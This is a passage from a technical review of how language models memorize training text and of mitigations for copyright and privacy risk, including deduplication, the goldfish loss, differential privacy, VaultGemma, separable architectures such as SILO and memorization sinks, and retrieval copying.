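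The timing of the copies also affects memorization. Wei and colleagues inserted the texts into the training of 1-billion-parameter models only during certain parts of the run. A model trained on them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end. A model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on the same copies spread over the whole run. A developer could therefore put risky sources first if it can identify them. This is feasible for a collection of customer emails, but not for a song whose lyrics are scattered over the web. Wei and colleagues warn that dilution and ordering may not remove every copyright or privacy problem.

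Models memorize famous books best, and one experiment suggests that this is mainly because famous books have more copies online. When researchers inserted passages from popular and unpopular public-domain books into the training data equally often, the models memorized both about equally well, with only a slight advantage for popular books in the larger models.

After the 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on an inserted biography only 16 times in the smaller dataset, someone who already knew most of the biography could recover a missing detail with close to 100 percent accuracy. Someone who knew only the person's name was much less accurate.

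Wei and colleagues also used three unlearning methods to try to remove some of the inserted texts. All three damaged the model's memory of similar texts that it was supposed to keep, so removing pretraining data is no more precise than removing fine-tuning data was in the earlier tests.

### Openly licensed text

A developer can avoid most copyright disputes by leaving out works whose owners have not given permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, which its makers believe is the largest of its kind. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on it and report that these are comparable to models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

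The Comma result shows that a developer loses little by choosing licensed text over the same amount of other text, but not that there is enough licensed text to train a leading model. The two Comma models were trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.

A model trained only on licensed text can still memorize it. The Comma models should not be able to recite a whole modern novel unless its owner released it under an open licence, but they are still likely to memorize passages that occur often in the Common Pile. An open licence may also set conditions, such as crediting the author, that a model will not necessarily meet when it recites the text. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to worry about copied code even when the original is open source. Licensed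 documents can also contain quotations from protected text, much as the licensed pictures used to train CommonCanvas included photographs of Disney characters.

A licence also does not resolve privacy concerns. A public court judgment, for example, can contain a person's name, address and medical history. Developers can run software that finds and removes personal details, but Shilov and colleagues note that it makes mistakes and that what counts as personal depends on the context. Filtering can also change the attitudes a model learns, but developers then have to judge what a document expresses as well as who owns it.

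### The goldfish loss

Ordinary pretraining rewards the model for predicting every token of every document. Hans and colleagues proposed leaving some tokens out of this calculation. Their objective, the goldfish loss, is

L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, Gᵢ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. About one token in k gets a zero, so with k = 4 the loss covers about three-quarters of the tokens. The omitted tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't trained to predict them at those positions. When it later generates the passage, it has to predict them from its general knowledge of language, and one wrong token usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

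The choice of tokens to leave out must be the same each time a passage appears. If the developer picked them at random and the passage occurred ten times, the chance of a given token being left out every time with k = 4 would be 0.25^10, or about one in a million, so the model would eventually train on the whole passage. Hans and colleagues instead run the 13 tokens before each position through a hash function that gives a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 1/k, they leave out the token at that position. The same 13 tokens always give the same number, so the same tokens are left out in every exact copy.

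Hashing the previous 13 tokens is a compromise. If the hash used only the previous seven, the model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with the word "Power". A run of 13 tokens is rare enough that a model seldom needs to learn exactly what follows it.

To see the effect on a 50-token passage with k = 4, suppose that 12 tokens are left out and 38 are not. If the model has memorized the 38 with a probability of 0.99 each and guesses each of the others with a probability of 0.5, the whole passage has a probability of

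0.99^38 × 0.5^12 ≈ 0.00017,

or about 1 in 6,000. Under the ordinary objective it was 0.61. The result depends on how predictable the text is. If the model can guess the missing tokens with a probability of 0.9, the passage still appears in about 19 percent of attempts, which is likely for a standard contract clause but not for a distinctive paragraph of a novel.

### Tests and costs of the goldfish loss

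In the harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary objective, the model memorized 84 of them word for word. With the goldfish loss at k = 4, it memorized none, but its continuations still had more words in the same order as the originals than those of a model that had not been trained on the articles.

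A more realistic test used a model with 1.1 billion parameters, whose pretraining data included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With k at 3 or 4, the model reproduced about as much of the passages as a model that had not trained on them. With the hashed version at k = 4, the model's output first differed from the original at an omitted token in 81 percent of cases, so the method seems to work for the intended reason.

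The goldfish model learns more slowly. To train on 20 billion tokens with k = 4, the developer has to process 26.7 billion, a third more. With that adjustment, the goldfish model predicted new text as well as the ordinary one, and its scores on standard tests were not consistently lower.

A larger k costs less but leaves longer stretches without a gap. If the gaps fall independently, the trade-off looks like this:

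| k | Extra text to process | Chance that a 50-token passage has no gap | Chance that a 4-token phone number has no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | about 1 in a quadrillion | 6% |
| 4 | 33% | about 1 in 2 million | 32% |
| 50 | 2% | 36% | 92% |

The last column shows a weakness of the goldfish loss that tests on long articles do not reveal. The loss suits articles and books much better than phone numbers, because a short piece of personal information can easily fall between the tokens that the loss skips. Even if one of its tokens is skipped, someone can try the possible values.

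Hans and colleagues left open whether the method would work on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters with only 2 percent of the tokens omitted (k = 50). After 128 exposures to each text, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most texts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The continuations were 500 tokens long and would have contained about ten gaps each. More than a third of 50-token passages would contain no gaps, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method works on passages that short.

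*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested the goldfish loss with k = 2 on much larger models, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, by training finished models further on repeated text. Exact copying fell to about the level for text that the models had not seen in this further training. It rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because that model had already memorized some of the omitted tokens during its original pretraining. The goldfish loss can't protect text that a model learned before the developer started using the loss.

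Near-copies are a problem here too. If one word of a passage changes, the hash changes for the next 13 positions, and with k = 4 a token there that was left out of the loss in the original has a three-in-four chance of being included in the altered copy. With enough variants, the model can learn all the omitted tokens. Hans and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the thousands of variants that Shilov and colleagues found in SlimPajama suggest that the risk is real for the most widely copied texts.

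The goldfish loss also doesn't hide that a text was in the training data, because the model still trains on most of it. One test identified well over 60 percent of the training documents while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of the others. Hans and colleagues say that the method comes with no guarantee. They suggest that developers could apply it only to risky sources, so that a model could still recite texts such as the Gettysburg Address. But if a protected passage also appears in a source that the model trains on without gaps, such as a blog that quotes it, the model can learn the missing words there.

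### A limit on what one example can change

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one more example. Because training is partly random, each set can lead to many different models. Training M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

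and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Adding or removing one example can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the example would have no effect at all. The limit also covers anything that people later do with the model, so it needs no list of prompts or protected works.

Developers have to decide what counts as one example. It could be a sequence of a fixed number of tokens, a document, or everything one person wrote. If it is a sequence, a letter that fills three sequences gets weaker protection than a letter that fits in one.

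The usual method, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes how each training step adjusts the weights. In an ordinary step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one the direction in which the weights should move to predict it better, and averages the results. Call the result for one example its gradient g, and its length ‖g‖. Private training first shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C:

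g′ = g × min(1, C/‖g‖).

Clipping shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a limit, C. An unusual email might produce a gradient of length 20 where most examples produce one of about 0.5. With C = 1, clipping shortens the email's gradient to a twentieth of its length. The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the number of examples in the batch. Since no example can shift the sum by more than C, noise of a similar size makes it hard to tell whether the email was in the batch.

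Patterns shared across the batch, such as the rules of grammar, add up and stand out from the noise, while a detail that occurs in only one example does not. Each further step that uses the data weakens the guarantee somewhat, so the developer must choose enough noise at the start to cover the whole run. The noise slows learning, and clipping every example separately takes more computing power.

### Why ten copies escape

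The guarantee covers one example, but a passage that occurs ten times may be in ten examples. Clipping limits each copy separately, and all ten push the weights in the same direction. To compare a model trained on all the copies with one trained on none, the inequality has to be applied once for each copy. For c copies this gives

P[with the copies] ≤ e^(cε) × P[without them] + δ × (e^(cε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

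With ε = 2, one copy can multiply a probability by at most e^2, or about 7.4, and ten copies can multiply it by up to e^20, or about 485 million. Suppose someone uses the model to guess a ten-digit phone number once, and δ is one in ten billion. If the model had never seen the number, the guess would also have a one in ten billion chance of being right.

| Copies in the training data | Largest multiplier | Highest chance that the guess is right |
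|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 10 | 485 million | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | 26 billion | no limit |

For a long passage, which an untrained model would almost never produce, the main weakness in the guarantee is the δ term. It reaches about 0.8 percent at ten copies and exceeds 100 percent at 13, at which point the guarantee no longer limits the probability of any text.

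These figures are upper limits, and a privately trained model may memorize far less than they allow. But the guarantee is the main reason to accept the drawbacks of private training, and it stops being useful for the texts that models memorize most. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that developers still have to deduplicate their data when they use differential privacy. Near-copies make deduplication difficult, because an altered copy also counts as a separate example. By contrast, the goldfish loss can remain effective after 100 exact repetitions, as the Wikipedia test showed, but it provides no guarantee even for a single copy.

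### VaultGemma

For years, developers mostly used differential privacy when fine-tuning, which takes much less computing power than pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that this can create a false sense of security, because a company may call the resulting model private when only the fine-tuning data is protected and text from pretraining can still leak. Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. It trained the model on the same data mixture as the Gemma 2 models and published the weights, so outsiders can test it.

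Its makers acknowledge that it performs worse than models trained without differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured one part of this gap by having models write about given topics and checking what share of their factual claims were correct.

| Model | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
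| Gemma 3 1B, ordinary training | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma 1B, private training | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, ordinary training, 2019 | 27.7% | 39.1% |

On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than a model from 2019. About 10 percent of its science texts had at least half their claims correct, compared with 27 percent of Gemma 3's. On a third set of topics, the three models ranked in the same order as on AI topics. Differential privacy is probably not the only reason VaultGemma did worse than Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is newer than the Gemma 2 series whose data VaultGemma shares. A fair comparison would need an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without clipping and noise.

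VaultGemma is also very small. It shows that private pretraining is possible, but not how much quality a model as large as those behind commercial chatbots would lose if trained this way.

### Do models need to memorize?

Some loss of factual knowledge may be unavoidable. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that an algorithm may have to memorize rare examples to be as accurate as possible. He studied classification, in which a model assigns a label y to an input x, such as the name of a species to a photograph. In his sense, an algorithm memorizes an example to the extent that its presence in the training data changes the prediction for it:

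memorization = P[correct label | trained with the example] − P[correct label | trained without it].

Many datasets have a long tail, a large number of categories that each occur rarely. Suppose 10 percent of the photographs people submit show species that occur only once in the training data. An algorithm that learns nothing from single examples will get nearly all of those wrong. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, explains that during training a mislabelled photograph looks just like the only good photograph of a rare bird. Since the algorithm can't pick out the useful examples, the best policy is to memorize both.

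Experiments with image classifiers support the theory, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples also help a model combine what it has learned. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

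The argument is a direct objection to differential privacy, which limits exactly the quantity that Feldman defined. Suppose only one document contains a rare fact, and a model trained without that document would state the fact correctly 1 percent of the time. If the document is included, private training with ε = 2 limits that rate to about 7.4 percent. There is almost no limit for a fact that appears in ten documents. Private training should therefore reduce a model's knowledge of the rarest facts first. VaultGemma's lower factual accuracy is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

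Models need to memorize some facts, but that is a much weaker argument for letting them memorize whole passages. A model can know who runs a company without remembering the 50 tokens around the name in a press release. Hubble trained one set of models on differently worded versions of each biography, and these models could still recover personal details. When the number of copies was high, the larger one recovered details from the name alone even better than the model trained on identical copies. Paraphrases do little to make a model memorize exact wording, so a developer could replace some repeated passages with paraphrases and keep most of the facts. This would help a novelist whose wording might be reproduced, but not the person in the biography, whose private details the model could still reveal.

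The goldfish loss falls in between. If a fact appears in several wordings, the loss skips different words in each, so the model can still learn the fact. If a fact appears in only one sentence and the loss skips the key word, the model may never learn it.

### Choosing before the training run

A developer has to choose all these measures before knowing which works will cause trouble. It can add a patch after a complaint, but changing the number of omitted tokens or the amount of noise means training the model again. Small trial runs help, but they can mislead because larger models memorize more. They also take a lot of computing. The Hubble models, with at most 8 billion parameters, took about 200,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

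Deduplication is the easiest choice to defend, because it saves training time and rarely makes a model worse. Whether the goldfish loss is worth using depends on the source of the text. Processing a third more text from a collection of novels may cost less than one lawsuit over them, but doing so for a leading model's entire training set would be very expensive. Differential privacy makes most sense for data such as medical notes, where each person appears only a few times and a single leak would do serious harm, and when users don't need the model to know rare facts.

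These methods don't help with models already in use. A company that regularly trains new models can adopt them for the next one, but it has to train that model from random weights. If it continues from an old model to save money, as companies often do, the new model will retain whatever the old one had memorized.

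## Architectures that keep source text separable

A developer who expects removal requests can design a model so that text they may later have to withhold is stored in a part they can switch off, while grammar, reasoning and common knowledge are stored in weights that every request uses. They can then remove a work by deleting the part that holds it, without retraining or unlearning. The removable part can be a collection of text outside the model or a set of weights inside it. Deletion works only if the shared weights have not also learned the text.

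### A text store beside the model

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on public-domain text and permissively licensed code. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books, news and private emails, in a separate store that the model retrieves from when generating output.

For each token of the stored text, the store holds the token and a list of numbers representing the words before it. When the model has to choose its next token, it represents its own text so far in the same way, and a search finds the most similar stored contexts. The tokens that followed those contexts give a second set of probabilities, in which closer matches count for more. SILO mixes the two:

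p = λ × p_model + (1 − λ) × p_store,

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the text so far is about a wizard on his way to prison. The model alone gives "Azkaban" a probability of 0.01. The store contains the Harry Potter books and gives it 0.8, so the mixture is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.25. If the developer deletes the books and no other stored text mentions Azkaban, p_store falls to 0 and the mixture falls to 0.007. But if the model had learned the line during training and gave "Azkaban" 0.9 by itself, the mixture would still be 0.63 after the books were deleted.

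The store made up for most of what the model had missed in training. On eight kinds of text that its training data covered only partly or not at all, the model's average perplexity was 19.0 alone and 12.0 with a store of similar text. Pythia, a model of about the same size trained on the Pile, scored 11.3. SILO beat Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes. The store helped least with books, the kind of text that authors are suing over, where it reduced perplexity only from 19.3 to 17.4, compared with Pythia's 12.6. The store also makes the model considerably slower, and a larger store slows it further.

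Min and colleagues tested deletion on the seven Harry Potter books. They measured how well SILO predicted each book with the other six in the store, then with none of them. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model without a store, so deletion removed most of the store's benefit. This did not test extraction, because the book being predicted was never in the store.

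### Facts in a database

SILO consults its store for every token, but Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look up only specific facts in a database. Each fact is stored as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace and Ajaccio. An annotating model marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced 54.6 million entries.

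In pretraining, the loss skips the value of each fact, much as the goldfish loss skips some tokens. The model learns to write the query "Napoleon, birthplace" but is not trained to predict "Ajaccio". When it later writes such a query, a program finds the closest entry and inserts the value into the text.

Removing a fact means deleting its entry. The researchers tested this with a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU, a set of invented authors used in unlearning research. After they deleted the entries for 5 percent of the data, a statistical test found no difference between the model and one that had never trained on that data, though this does not prove that nothing was left. Deleting the entries did not reduce the model's general ability, whereas the unlearning method NPO did.

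The largest model that Zhao and colleagues pretrained had 382 million parameters. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept to a similar size, 360 million, but used 90 billion tokens of web text and a database of 2.2 billion entries, each of which can be any short piece of text. The model searches with its internal state instead of a written query. It scored 21.7 percent on a test of difficult factual questions, about the same as GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is impressive for its size, but the test was designed to measure what models know from memory, and this model could look up facts in its database.

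The researchers also switched the database off to see what the model had stored in its weights. The scores below are out of 100, and the ordinary model is the same size and was trained on the same text.

| Test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Questions about obscure subjects | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Difficult factual questions | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
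| Completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Accuracy of written biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

Feldman and colleagues cite the drop between the last two columns as evidence that the knowledge has moved out of the weights. The first column is a better comparison because it shows what the weights would have learned without a database. By that standard, the evidence is mixed. With the database off, the model knows much less trivia than an ordinary one, but it knows almost as much about obscure subjects and writes more accurate biographies. Ordinary models of this size know so little that some of these tests have little room to show a reduction. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights.

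These designs do less to keep exact wording out of the weights. The loss skips the fact but still trains the model on the rest of the sentence. With 2.2 billion entries from about 93 billion tokens, there is roughly one skipped fact for every 42 tokens, so many 50-token passages would have none. The model could memorize an entire paragraph of fiction that has no dates or place names.

### Memory blocks by topic

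In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) attached extra weights, rather than text, to a small model. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, divided each group into 16 more, and repeated this until they had 65,536 groups at the fourth level. A group at any level can have its own block of weights. Training on a document adjusts the shared model and the blocks of the groups that document belongs to. When a user asks a question, the system fetches the blocks for the question's topic.

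The aim was to give small devices access to more knowledge than fits in their working memory. Rare facts survive training better in the memory blocks because documents on other topics do not overwrite them. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number for 17 percent of the chemical elements that appeared least often in its training data. Adding about 10 percent more weights, fetched from memory, raised this to 83 percent. The largest memory banks held 21 billion parameters.

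Deleting a block removes what it has learned, but blocks are organized by topic rather than by owner. At the finest level, each block serves about 49,000 documents on average, so a developer who deleted one to remove a single novel would also lose some of what the model had learned from the other documents. Traces of the novel could remain in the broader blocks and the shared model, which were also trained on it. Pouransari and colleagues say that privacy and knowledge editing are not their focus.

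### An expert for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (2025) divides a model by data owner. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers contain several parallel modules, called experts, and only some of them process each token. Each owner trains an expert on its own data, and the developer then combines the experts. If a publisher withdraws, the developer leaves out that publisher's expert, along with everything it learned from the publisher's archive.

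This approach suits a few owners with large collections. It would be impractical for a million individual authors, because every new expert adds weights to the model. An expert can also memorize its owner's text, so the combined model may recite that text as long as it includes the expert. An owner who wants to contribute knowledge but not wording would also need an output filter or another control.

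### Steering text into chosen weights

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes part of a single model removable. The layers of a language model contain many small processing units called neurons, and the developer reserves some of them for chosen text. For a document x, the training algorithm changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η × m(x) × g,

where g is the gradient for that weight and η is the size of the step. The mask m(x) is 1 if the document may change the weight and 0 if it may not. The chosen text still passes through the whole model, but it changes only the weights of the reserved neurons. The developer deletes those neurons after training.

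Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried a similar scheme on children's stories, repeating some of them many times. Only the reserved neurons could learn from the repeated stories. The other neurons could not use those stories to learn about language, so the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions worse still, because the rest of the model had come to depend on them.

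Researchers with a rival method produced these results using their own version of the scheme. They later accepted that giving each source its own weights can work when the sources are few and broad.

Their alternative, memorization sinks, lets the shared neurons learn from all the text. In the small-scale tests, 70 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers were always on, and the other 30 percent formed a pool of sinks. Each text's identifier switched on a fixed 30 percent of the pool whenever that text appeared. After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool.

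Memorized wording collects in the pool of sinks because the shared neurons forget it faster. Between two appearances of a passage, training on thousands of other texts partly overwrites what the shared neurons learned from it. The passage's sinks are active for fewer of those texts, so they retain more of it. Once the sinks predict the passage well, the remaining error is small, and further training on the passage changes the shared neurons little.

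The largest test used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2 billion tokens of text. Under ordinary training, the average loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained model did.

Closing half the gap may be enough to stop most random reproduction. Suppose the loss per token is 1.6 on new text and 0.008 on memorized text, or probabilities of about 0.2 and 0.99. At the halfway loss of about 0.8, a token has a probability of about 0.45, and a 50-token passage would practically never appear in a random sample. But the correct token may still be the most probable one at each step, and then greedy decoding would reproduce the passage. Some passages may also have hardly changed, since the result is an average. Ghosal and colleagues leave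 tests of deliberate extraction to future work.

### Six million removable articles

Switching off the whole pool also removes any quotations stored there that users want. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made it possible to remove one source at a time. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, with 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks in each layer. An article's title determines which 100 sinks are switched on. Giving every article its own 100 sinks would require 600 million neurons per layer, but articles can share sinks because each uses a different combination.

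To remove an article, the system replaces its combination with that of the most similar remaining article. The model then lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that other articles also contained, closely matching a model retrained without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds of facts at about the same rate. On general language tests, the model did as well as an ordinary one.

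The researchers also removed the Harry Potter books from a model. They report that the removal withstood both attempts to extract the books and the kind of further training that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. This is the most direct evidence that taking out a removable part can keep a model from reproducing wording as well as facts.

However, switching off a combination leaves its weights in place. If the developer publishes the model, anyone who knows the masking program and an article's title can work out the combination and turn it back on. The developer can prevent this by permanently setting the article's 100 sinks to zero, but each sink also serves about 75,000 other articles. One such deletion destroys 1/80 of the pool. If the combinations are random, the share left after n deletions is

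(1 − 1/80)^n.

About half of the pool remains after 55 deletions, and about 8 percent after 200. A larger pool would last longer, but with these numbers the permanent method could not handle thousands of requests. The tests used the reversible method, which suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

### Copies on the wrong side

Each of these designs depends on identifying a text's source, which is difficult when many sites copy the text. In the Wikipedia model, content that several sources share tends to end up in the shared neurons. That suits widely known facts, but if hundreds of websites carry the same song lyrics and each counts as a separate source, the lyrics will also end up there, and switching off one site's neurons will not remove them.

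A developer could treat all the copies as one source, but would first have to find them. Memorization sinks still worked when up to 10 percent of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but they isolated the text much less well at 50 percent. Near-copies like those Shilov and colleagues found in SlimPajama could easily push the share of wrong identifiers past 10 percent.

The other designs have the same difficulty. SILO's licensed training text may quote protected books. If two publishers in a FlexOlmo model hold the same article, removing one publisher's expert leaves the other's, which was also trained on the article. In a fact database, a fact the developer deletes may remain in an entry from another document. Copyright doesn't protect facts, but someone who wants a home address removed needs every entry containing it deleted. The developer can at least search a database for the address,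 which it cannot do with a model's weights.

### Copying from the store

A system can still copy text from its datastore even if that text is kept out of the model's weights. Min and colleagues acknowledge this about SILO and suggest adding separate measures against verbatim copying. The risk is most obvious in retrieval-augmented generation, where the system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, so the model can repeat a paragraph it never trained on.

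Commercial products already work this way. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes a lawsuit that CNN filed against the AI search company Perplexity in May 2026 over more than 17,000 works. CNN alleges that Perplexity's browser assistant reproduced text from a paywalled article while the page still showed a prompt to subscribe. If the allegation is true, removing the article from the model's training data would not have prevented this, because the assistant got the text from the page.

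Adding retrieval to an ordinary model does not make its training text separable. As Feldman and colleagues point out, such a model still keeps factual knowledge in its weights. The product can therefore copy text from either the weights or the retrieval store, and deleting a document from the store deals only with the second source.

Retrieval does make copying easier to control in one respect, because the system can identify the documents it has just used. A filter can compare the answer with those few documents instead of an index of the whole training set, and it could apply a different quotation limit for each owner. Min and colleagues suggest that some owners might allow their work in a retrieval store but not in training, since they could withdraw it later and receive credit or payment whenever it contributed to an answer.

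### Filling in blanks instead of writing left to right

Diffusion language models might reduce recitation without a separate store or separate weights. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over a number of steps, often several at a time. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a diffusion model with an ordinary one of the same size, trained on the same data with the same computing budget. They then fine-tuned both on emails from the energy company Enron, and did the same with LLaDA, a larger diffusion model that other researchers had pretrained.

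The test gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The table shows how many of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers each model had at least a 50% chance of completing correctly within 10,000 attempts.

| Model | Method | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1.1 billion parameters | Left to right | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | All blanks at once | 0 | 0 |
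| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | One blank at a time | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | All blanks at once | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | One blank at a time | 179 | 23 |

The difference between the two matched models is large, but the test may favour diffusion. Models are tested on continuing a text, which is what ordinary models learn to do, while diffusion models learn to fill in blanks scattered through a text. Luo and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gap.

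The number of steps matters because each correct token makes the others easier to predict. If the model fills two blanks together, each with a 0.5 probability of being right, the chance that both are right is 0.25. If it fills one first, and a correct token there raises the other's probability to 0.99, the chance is 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.5. Luo and colleagues prove that smaller steps never make an exact copy less likely if the model fills the blanks in a fixed order and correct context never makes its predictions worse.

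LLaDA's two rows come from the same weights, which evidently held many addresses that the model rarely produced when it filled all the blanks in a single step. Single-step generation therefore hides memorized text without removing it, and anyone who runs the model can choose more steps. LLaDA had also trained on about 150 times as many tokens as the ordinary model, so its higher figures can't be used to isolate the effect of size.

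### From small models to large ones

SILO, the fact databases and the memorization sinks were all tested on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. It is hard to predict how well they would work at that size. Larger models memorize more, so their shared weights might store more of the text meant for the removable part. But among the small models compared, memorization sinks damaged general ability less in the larger ones.

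Most of these designs also require a new training run. Apple's memory blocks can be added to a finished model, but they do not remove what that model has memorized. If a customer fine-tunes a model that uses its internal state to search a store, the changed weights may produce searches that no longer match the stored entries. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the store.

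## When the model echoes ideas and attitudes instead of wording

A model can absorb the plot of a novel, a popular myth or a prejudice and express it in new words. A filter can index the source text of a memorized passage, an unlearning method can target it, and a developer can delete extra copies of it before training. Ideas and attitudes are harder to control because they have no fixed string of tokens to search for and are usually spread over many documents. If a million web pages share a prejudice, deleting the worst thousand leaves 99.9 percent of them. Deduplication removes few of the rest, because they express the prejudice in different words.

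Echoed attitudes are also harder to prove than copied wording. Researchers can show that a model copied a paragraph by putting the two texts side by side. But a single answer seldom shows that a model is prejudiced, so they have to compare many answers to prompts that differ in only one respect.

### Copied plots and characters

Copyright in a novel covers more than its exact words. An American court explained in 1930 that otherwise "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". Copyright doesn't protect general ideas, so anyone can write about a school for wizards, but a story that follows the events of the first Harry Potter book with the same characters may infringe.

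In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of copying. To test for copied wording, they gave models 200 words of a novel and compared the continuation with the novel's next 50 words. To test for copied plots and characters, they chose 118 copyrighted novels with published study guides and had GPT-4 list about twenty main events from each guide's summary. They then asked models to write an original story, starting from an opening based on one of those events. A story counted as copying the plot if it contained more than five of the listed events, and as copying characters if it used more than three of the book's characters, not counting any named in the prompt.

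The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B. The first three columns show the percentage of outputs that counted as copies, and the last shows a score from 0 to 100 on factual questions about the books.

| Version of Llama 3 70B | Wording | Plot | Characters | Facts about the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| Base model, told not to copy | 11.0 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 39.9 |
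| Base model with MemFree | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 | 40.0 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 30.2 |

MemFree, the filter that blocks known sequences of tokens, stopped almost all copying of wording but had no real effect on plots and characters. A low rate of exact copying is therefore weak evidence that a model's stories are original. The smaller Llama 3 8B copied wording in only 0.2 percent of cases but copied characters in 4.5 percent.

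Post-training reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3 70B, though the model's score for facts about the books also fell by about a quarter. The cause is hard to identify because Meta has not published the data it used. Other models improved less evenly. Instruction tuning cut Mixtral 8x7B's copying of wording from 1.0 to 0.1 percent, but its copying of plots rose from 1.3 to 2.0 percent.

These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, since each prompt began with a scene from the novel. When Chen and colleagues compared the automatic checker with human readers, about a third of the events it reported were not in the story, although it was much better at finding names. A developer could use such a checker to block outputs that copy a plot, but it would need a list of events for every protected novel and would also block some original stories.

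### Common falsehoods

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70 percent of the web pages that answer some question repeat a myth, and the other 30 percent give the correct answer. If a model gives the myth a probability of q, its average loss on these pages is

−[0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)],

which is lowest when q is 0.7. A model that predicts the web better will get closer to 0.7, and under greedy decoding it will then repeat the myth every time.

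*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested for this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. The models tested included GPT-2 and GPT-3. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, and people on 94 percent. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most language tests. Lin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning models to do something other than imitate the web would improve truthfulness more than making them larger.

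The 58 percent figure is now mainly of historical interest, because those models predate chatbots trained on human judgements. Post-training is well suited to correcting myths, since people who compare two answers can look up which one is right. It will not help when they believe the myth themselves and do not check.

Removing the myth from the pretraining data is less attractive. Many pages mention a myth to correct it, and a crude filter would delete those too. A model trained without the myth may also be worse at helping a user who believes it.

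### Prejudice against dialects

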